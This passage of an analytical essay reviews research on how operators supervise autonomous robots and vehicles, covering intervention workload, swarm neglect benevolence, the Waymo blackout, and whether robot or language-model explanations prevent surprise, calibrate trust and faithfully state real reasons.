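An operator can also intervene too much without controlling a vehicle manually. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart had people supervise a simulated network of unmanned vehicles of different types. Software divided the tasks among the vehicles and prompted the operator to consider new plans at one of three rates.

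If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a new plan, a prompt every 2 minutes uses a sixth of their time, and a prompt every 30 seconds uses two thirds. In the experiment, rapid replanning could cause a high workload and make the system perform worse. Poor performance was also associated with a lack of agreement between operator and automation about when to accept new plans.

This fits the idea that resisting a capable planner wastes its abilities. But operators who were already struggling may have been more likely to disagree with the software, in which case the disagreement was partly a result of their difficulties. Part of the burden also came from how often the software prompted them, since even an operator who trusted every plan would have had to read the prompts.

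In a follow-up study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could adjust the prompting rate themselves. Most did, but their starting rate significantly influenced the rates they chose later. How often an operator revises a plan may therefore depend partly on a default that someone else set.

Accepting every plan would not be a good policy either. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe automated planners as faster than people at choosing paths and allocating resources, but sometimes unable to handle unforeseen events. If a bridge has collapsed but is still on the planner's map, the operator should immediately reject any plan that uses it. She may miss the problem if she has spent the past hour reworking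 the software's plans for small improvements.

### When waiting improves the result

In the fan-out formula, a robot can be neglected for only so long before its performance suffers. In a robot swarm, neglect can be useful. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that each react to their neighbours, so a command takes time to spread. In 2012, researchers introduced the term neglect benevolence for cases in which the operator gets a better result by letting the swarm settle before giving the next command.

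Suppose fifty robots are heading east and their operator tells them to turn north. The robots at the front turn first, and the rest follow as they copy their neighbours. Halfway through, the group looks ragged, and she sends a correction. The front robots respond at once and move out of range of the robots behind, which can no longer copy them, so the swarm splits in two. If she had waited ten seconds, the group would have closed up by itself, and the same correction might have worked.

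In this example, her second command could be sensible and still do harm because of its timing. A halfway state is also likely to surprise someone who doesn't know how the swarm settles, and that surprise would prompt her to step in at the wrong moment. The effect depends on robots influencing one another, which the search robots in Brisbane mostly didn't do. An operator with one robot in an office building can stop it without causing this problem.

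### The San Francisco blackout

An operator can also run out of capacity when nobody distrusts the machines. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo's driverless cars stood still at intersections. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Waymo later said the blackout had caused a surge in requests for remote assistance, which overwhelmed the system. Tesla, a competitor, cited the event as a reason to question how reliable robotaxis are.

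The fan-out formula shows how this can happen. Waymo has roughly 43 cars for each assistant on duty. If a request takes 20 seconds to answer, an assistant can keep up as long as each car sends no more than about one request every 14 minutes. If each car in a blackout sent one every 2 minutes instead, an assistant could support only seven cars, and the 70 or so assistants on duty could support about 490 between them.

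The 20-second and 2-minute figures are invented, and Waymo's whole fleet is never in one city, but the example shows why an average is a poor guide to an emergency. On a normal day, one car meets a road closure while thousands of others drive on without help. In a blackout, many cars face the same problem at once. More trust would not have shortened the queue, because the assistants were answering requests and had not chosen to intervene. The company could have employed more assistants or made the cars better at handling a blackout on their own.

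A rescue team could face the same difficulty if smoke filled a building and all the team's robots requested help at once. If the operator were busy steering one robot unnecessarily, the others would wait longer, but some would have to wait anyway.

### How much of the benefit is lost

Running fewer robots doesn't always mean getting less done. Olsen and Goodrich describe task saturation, in which adding robots stops helping because there is too little work for them or because they get in each other's way. *PA-SaR* (2026) gives an example from a simulated fire, in which robots guided ten victims to safety. The researchers ran 100 cases, each with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 robots, and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the first pair of robots adds 0.76 rescues per run, the second 0.51, the third 0.26 and the fourth only 0.01.

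An operator whose distrust reduced her team from eight robots to six would lose almost nothing in this fire. If it reduced her team from six to two, she would lose about 0.77 rescues per run, out of roughly 3.4. The simulation had no remote operator, so these figures measure only the effect of having fewer robots. A larger building would probably give the seventh and eighth robots more to do.

Running as many robots as the formula allows may also be unwise. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined a computer simulation with an experiment on several operators working together, and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. If an operator can manage at most six robots and runs all six, she has no time left when something goes wrong. If caution leads her to run five, she may do better than a colleague who trusts the robots completely and runs six.

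*Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) studied how people want to instruct several robots in ordinary language. Many participants preferred to assign tasks themselves because they thought this was quicker, while others wanted the robots to do familiar tasks alone and ask about unfamiliar ones. Assigning tasks personally may be quicker, but an operator who assigns every task becomes a bottleneck as the number of robots grows.

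The fifth premise is strongest for an operator who has several robots and spends more time on each than it needs. The loss then follows almost directly from the arithmetic of dividing her time, and the experiments from 2025 show that a person's estimate of a robot limits how many she can run. With a single robot, the loss depends on whether she has something more useful to do than steer, such as looking at pictures of survivors.

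"Forfeits" overstates the loss in both cases. The operator who went from six robots to two still has twice as many as someone who must drive one continuously. In Brisbane, intervention made the operators' work harder and delayed their reports, but their teams still found more objects. An operator who micromanages may also keep one benefit of autonomy. If the radio link fails while she is steering, the robot can still drive back into range, provided its software takes over without waiting for her to let go of the joystick.

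## Whether explanations prevent surprise and restore trust

Suppose the robot in the office building had announced "broken glass by the door, going round" as it turned left. The route, delay and video would have been the same, but the operator would have known the reason for the detour. If the argument about surprise is right, the announcement should have made the detour less surprising, preserved her trust and kept her from using the controls.

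Researchers can therefore use explanations to test the argument as well as to restore trust, but the results are hard to interpret. An explanation may fail because it came too late or addressed the wrong difference. It may also succeed only because people like a robot that talks, or because they take fluent speech as a sign of competence. A fair comparison needs a robot that talks as much but gives no reasons.

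### The experiment that Reitter and colleagues planned

Reitter and colleagues designed an experiment on this question. Participants would monitor a simulated robot exploring furnished offices while doing a second task that drew their eyes away from it. The robot would explain itself aloud, for example with "I see a table and some glass shards on the ground", and then say it had planned a path around them. Participants could accept the explanation, check it against the simulated video or reject it.

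| Version | When the robot explains | What it could do about surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Never | Nothing |
| On request | When the operator asks | Repair a surprise, but hardly prevent one |
| Continuous | All the time, in detail | Prevent surprise, at a high cost in attention |
| Selective | When its path departs from the one the path-planning model predicts | Prevent surprise, if the model is right about the operator |

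The researchers planned to measure trust with a questionnaire and through neglect tolerance, and to have participants rank the versions. They expected people to trust all three talking versions more than the silent one, but to do best at both tasks with the selective version. They wanted 40 participants but had not finished the experiment when the paper appeared, and they do not seem to have published results since.

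The study included no question about how surprised participants were. If the selective version had done no better than silence, it could have been because surprise doesn't matter or because the model had failed to predict it.

In the follow-up experiment, each participant would use a good robot and a bad one under each condition. The bad robot avoids harmless glass and drives into water. A successful explanation would widen the gap between people's trust in the good robot and their trust in the bad one, rather than simply raise trust.

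### When to speak

The selective version explains only surprising choices, to reduce the time the operator spends listening. Suppose a robot makes 60 route choices an hour, ten of which would surprise its operator, and each explanation lasts six seconds. Explaining every choice would take six minutes an hour, or half an hour for five such robots. Explaining only the surprising ones would take one minute an hour per robot.

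No model of an operator will be that accurate. If the software predicts seven of the ten surprises and also explains five routes she expected, she hears 12 explanations, which take 72 seconds. Three surprises still go unexplained. That is probably a good tradeoff unless one of the three makes her take over.

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, want robots to explain themselves before anyone is surprised. They point out that most systems explain only when a user asks, and argue that a short, timely explanation can stop people from mistaking correct behaviour for a fault. They sort explanations by purpose, focus on those that deal with violated expectations, and list triggers for offering them.

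Reitter and colleagues use only one trigger for explanations, the shape of the robot's path. Additional triggers can cover more cases. A robot that drops to half speed because a motor is overheating may follow exactly the route the model predicts, so comparing routes would not produce an explanation, although the operator might well wonder what was wrong. But each additional trigger needs its own model of what the operator expects, and each can cause false alarms.

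### The smallest useful correction

A robot that has reason to speak also needs something to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two models. One is the model the robot plans with, which includes its map, its goal and the cost of each action. The other is the operator's understanding of that model. The robot's plan puzzles her when it costs more in her model than the best plan she can see there:

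C(robot's plan) > C(best plan in her model)

C is the cost according to the operator's model. An explanation is a set of changes to that model, and it is complete if the changes make the robot's plan the best one in the model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set that does this.

Suppose a robot has to reach a stairwell after part of a building has collapsed, and the operator has only the original floor plan.

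| Route | Length | Operator's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 m | Open | Rubble in the way |
| Through the kitchen | 15 m | Solid wall | Open, because the wall has collapsed |
| Round the back | 22 m | Open | Open |

The maps also differ on a storeroom, which is full of rubble but isn't on any of the routes. The robot sets off for the kitchen.

If the robot mentions only the rubble in the corridor, the operator expects it to go round the back, and it still seems to be heading for a wall. If the robot mentions only the collapsed wall, she can see that the kitchen route is possible, but the route looks 5 metres longer than necessary. She needs both facts to see that the 15-metre kitchen route is the shortest way through, so together they form the minimally complete explanation. Mentioning the storeroom as well would take up her time without explaining anything.

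Chakraborti and colleagues also describe how the smallest explanation depends on when the robot gives it. Once the operator has watched the robot drive through the place where the wall stood, she can correct that part of her map herself, and the robot only needs to explain the corridor. Later information can also make a minimal explanation insufficient. If the robot later mentions that another wall has fallen, she may notice a 12-metre route and decide that choosing the kitchen was a mistake, unless the robot also mentions the deep water on that route.

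Sometimes the robot can avoid explaining by taking the route the operator expects, which the researchers call an explicable plan. If that route is open and only a metre longer, taking it is less trouble than making her listen to an explanation. In the collapsed building, the robot can't do this because rubble blocks the corridor she expects it to use.

The researchers tested these ideas with drawings of a search-and-rescue map. In one study, 22 people justified 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People evidently leave out irrelevant details only when they have a reason to.

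In the other study, 27 people played a commander who had to judge whether a robot's route was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly, and most participants agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But none of the robot's routes was impossible, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone notice that a robot's map was wrong.

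Participants didn't ask for explanations quite as the theory predicts. They went without one about 40% of the time when the route should have looked too long on their own map, and asked for one about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of comparing routes by eye and partly to a scoring system that encouraged caution. A robot that assumes its operator evaluates every route perfectly will misjudge when she needs help.

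### A robot that leaves the planned route

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether an explanation protects trust after a surprise. In the study, 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies from a helicopter, counting possible bombs along the way. On a training mission, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. On the real mission, it left that route before the river came into view, because the riverbed had dried up. For half of the participants, the robot announced its progress throughout both missions and, at the turn, said that it had found a faster route and why. It was silent for the other half.

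In *Explanations and trust*, people's trust fell after the silent robot's turn but held steady when the robot explained its turn. Right after the turn, people rated the explaining robot 1.2 points higher than the silent one on a seven-point scale. Talking alone is unlikely to account for this, because the explaining robot had also talked during the training mission, when the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Saying "turning right" without a reason might still have helped at the critical moment, but the results suggest that the reason matters.

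The result supports Reitter and colleagues on an important point, because the robot made the same turn in both groups and whether trust fell depended on what participants knew about it. Participants who heard the explanations did not report a higher workload.

Kox and colleagues then told half of each group that the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the mission had failed because the riverbed hadn't fully dried and quicksand had made it impossible to cross. Trust was 1.6 points higher after the good outcome than after the bad one. It was still 0.8 points higher on average for the robot that gave an explanation, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit of explaining depended on the outcome.

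This part of the result is less reassuring than it looks because participants seem to have given the robot about as much credit for its explanation in the failed missions, where the explanation had been wrong about the river. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it offers no evidence that people give less credit when an explanation turns out to be false.

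As in *Explanations and trust*, the robot's silent turn broke an agreed plan, and ratings of its integrity fell along with ratings of its ability. *When Robots Say No*, by Webb, Huang and colleagues, raises a similar worry about robots that decline a request, because a user in another part of the building may doubt the robot's integrity. An explanation may work partly by showing that the robot is still on the team's side, and doubt about that is a different problem from missing information about a river.

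### Whether people then leave the robot alone

Participants in the river study could only follow the robot, so the study did not test intervention. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) come closer to testing it in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*. Their 60 participants played the computer game Snake while a small robot drove across a grid on the table beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water or comets. Half also learned that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares.

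The game could not be paused, so anyone who looked at the robot for too long was likely to crash. Rosenthal and Carter measured reliance by key presses and crashes. Each person supervised three runs of about a minute, each on a different map.

Overall, the explanation made no significant difference to how people played or how much they said they trusted the robot. On the first two maps, people who had the explanation pressed more keys and crashed less often, but on the third map the difference disappeared. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the change could have come from the maps themselves, and the differences on individual maps were not significant. It is still plausible, as Rosenthal and Carter suggest, that an explanation tells people early on what they will soon learn by watching.

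If that is right, explanations should help most with a new robot, an unfamiliar building or a recent software update. An operator who has watched her robot avoid furniture for a month doesn't need it explained. But rare situations never become familiar, so an explanation of broken glass may be as useful in the second year as on the first day.

The explanation also gave people a standard to judge the robot by. Participants who knew it was supposed to avoid the squares gave their highest ratings of malfunction when it entered one. An explanation should help people recognize a robot's mistakes, even if that doesn't raise trust scores.

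Rosenthal and Carter explained the robot's general rule in advance, whereas Reitter and colleagues wanted it to justify a particular move as it happened. Nobody in the Snake experiment could take control either, and work by Desai and colleagues suggests that trust ratings do not reliably predict when people would have done so.

### Too much information, and too little

Designers can also put the robot's reasons on a screen instead of having it talk. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a US Army Research Laboratory test of this approach with a simulated ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The participants were 45 college students, 15 for each of three displays. The simplest display showed the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and radio. Another added map zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground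 could affect the robot, so that people could work out why its condition had changed. The fullest display also showed how uncertain this information was and the robot's predicted state at the end of the route.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Status and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 37.2 |
| Status, reasons and projections | 61.5 | 60.1 | 41.4 |

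Trust rose only with the middle display. This pattern was barely statistically significant, no two displays differed significantly from each other, and another trust questionnaire didn't show the pattern. Workload didn't differ significantly. On questions that all three groups had the information to answer, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%, so the extra information did not make people noticeably more aware of what was going on.

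Projections may still help prevent surprise, because this display projected the robot's resources, such as its battery, and not its next move. Boyce and colleagues did not test a line on the map showing where the robot is about to turn, which would give the operator in the office building the information she lacked.

The right amount of detail in an explanation may depend on its audience. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, showed three videos of missions to 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles. In each video, an operator typed a question, such as why the vehicle was spiralling up, into a chat system. Seven participants saw several possible reasons in detail, seven saw one detailed reason, and seven saw several reasons in a few words each.

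| Explanation style | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.3 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.0 | 68% |
| Several brief reasons | 5.9 | 72% |

Several brief reasons gave people the clearest sense of what the vehicle was doing, and this difference was significant. The differences in trust were not significant, as one would expect with seven people in a group. These participants already knew why an underwater vehicle surfaces for a satellite fix, so the extra detail may only have slowed them down, though a novice might need it. The researchers asked people whether they understood better but did not test whether they could predict the vehicle's next move.

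Explanations that gave only one reason had another problem. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived, so the system gave one reason and later a different one. To people who had seen only the first reason, the system seemed to have changed its mind. An explanation meant to prevent surprise can therefore cause it, and listing a second possibility from the start is a simple precaution.

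Software might adjust the amount of explanation to each person if it has some information about them. Vogel's bachelor's thesis, *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (2022), tested this in a simulated rescue game with 26 participants. The software estimated trust from how often a player ignored its suggestions, and gave more kinds of explanation when trust seemed low. Players trusted this version no more than one that picked its explanations at random, and they did no better in the game.

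Vogel suggests information overload or a design flaw as possible causes. The flaw seems more likely, because the software adjusted its explanations to an estimate of trust that had a correlation of only 0.19 with what players reported. A player may ignore a suggestion for reasons other than distrust, such as having a better idea or not seeing it in time. The selective scheme that Reitter and colleagues proposed has the same weakness, because it also depends on software correctly inferring a person's state of mind.

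### Explanations that help a bad robot

Dzindolet and colleagues gave an early warning about undue trust. Their participants relied more on an aid once they knew why it might err, whether or not the aid deserved the extra reliance. Researchers still often treat higher trust as a success. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) list several studies in which people trusted systems more when the systems explained their failures. That may be good for teamwork, though the explanation does not undo the failure.

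*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations from large language models, the software behind chatbots, lead people to trust wrong answers. Participants decided whether to accept a model's answer without being able to check it. Some also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer. The step-by-step reasoning and the later explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Only explanations that gave arguments for and against the answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

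A study of robots could easily miss this. In a hypothetical example, an operator sees 100 surprising decisions, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 60% of each kind.

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 | 15 | 55 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60 | 20 | 65 |
| Informative explanation | 60 | 10 | 75 |

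The persuasive explanation raises her acceptance of both kinds to 80%. Because the robot is usually right, her correct judgements rise from 55 to 65, and a researcher who looked only at trust and overall performance would see an improvement in both. But she also accepts five more wrong decisions. With a bad robot that is right only 25 times, the same explanation would lower her score from 45 to 35. The planned follow-up with a good and a bad robot would have exposed this problem, so its absence is a loss.

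A rescue robot could also use the for-and-against format. It might report that the straight route is 4 metres shorter, but that its laser has detected something on the floor that could be glass or a reflection. This tells the operator what to check, but it helps only if she can check it. In the office building, that patch looked like bare floor on the video, so she would have needed the laser readings as well.

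### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Kox and colleagues wrote their robot's messages in advance. A working robot has to produce its own, and developers increasingly use language models to write them. Young, Lian and colleagues built a robot guide dog that tells its user about obstacles and turns (*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, 2026). Every few seconds, software passes a list of detected objects to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes a message of at most eight words for the robot to speak. In two of the three versions, the model also receives the planned route.

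Twelve people walked with the robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They generally gave the highest ratings to the version that included the route and spoke every three seconds. A version that included the route but spoke every two seconds got lower ratings. At that rate, eight-word messages come to as many as 240 words a minute, which is faster than most people talk. It also used more camera frames for each message, so frequency may not fully explain the lower ratings.

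People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more. But the study didn't include a robot that gave no explanations, so it can't show that explaining raised trust. Someone who liked the robot's steadiness as they walked with it may have rated everything about it highly. A person holding the robot's harness also feels every turn, unlike a remote operator.

The messages also might not give the robot's real reasons. The language model received objects and waypoints, but the navigation software had chosen the route. If the robot turns right because the hallway does, and a chair is on the left, the model could easily write that the robot is moving right because of the chair. Even the version with no information about where the robot was going produced the message "Continue forward safely".

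The underwater vehicles' explanations had a similar gap. An expert watched recorded missions and explained what the vehicle was probably doing, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree that the chat system consulted. Because this method doesn't look inside the software, it works with any kind of vehicle, including one run by a neural network. But the answers are an expert's best guesses, and they may be wrong in just the unusual cases where an operator asks.

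An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the decision, whether or not those reasons are true. The robot at the river gave a faithful reason that was false, since the script had it turn because of a riverbed that hadn't fully dried. The guide dog's chair could really be there and still not be the reason for the dog's decision. An operator can catch a false reason by looking at the scene, but an unfaithful one may pass every check she can make and still mislead her about what the robot will do next.

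Researchers disagree about how faithful language models are when they explain their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts in a question that most affected a model's answer with the concepts its explanation mentioned. They did not always match, and the paper warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that such explanations reflect genuine introspection, because a model writes them by the same process that produces its answers and has no separate record of how it decided. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that existing faithfulness tests don't suit such explanations.

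*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict how a model will answer similar questions, which is close to what an operator wants from a mental model. The explanations did help, and a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

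That last result is discouraging for the guide dog, because the model that talks is separate from the software that steers and can only explain the software's choices as an outsider would. A single network that both drives and explains might do better, although the evidence so far comes from answering questions rather than moving around a building.

The safest course is to take the reason from the planning software. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) automatically generated explanations from the algorithms their simulated robot already used to make decisions, and reported improvements when they added these explanations. Route-planning software can compare the route it chose with the one the operator expected and report which obstacle or penalty accounts for the difference. A language model can then put that into words, as long as it adds no other reasons.

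For a robot run by a neural network, engineers can test a stated reason in a simulator. If the robot reports that it turned left along the wall to avoid broken glass, they can remove the glass, leave everything else unchanged, and run the robot again. If it drives straight to the door, the glass was at least part of the reason. If it still turns left, the explanation was false, and an operator who believed it will expect the wrong route in the next room.
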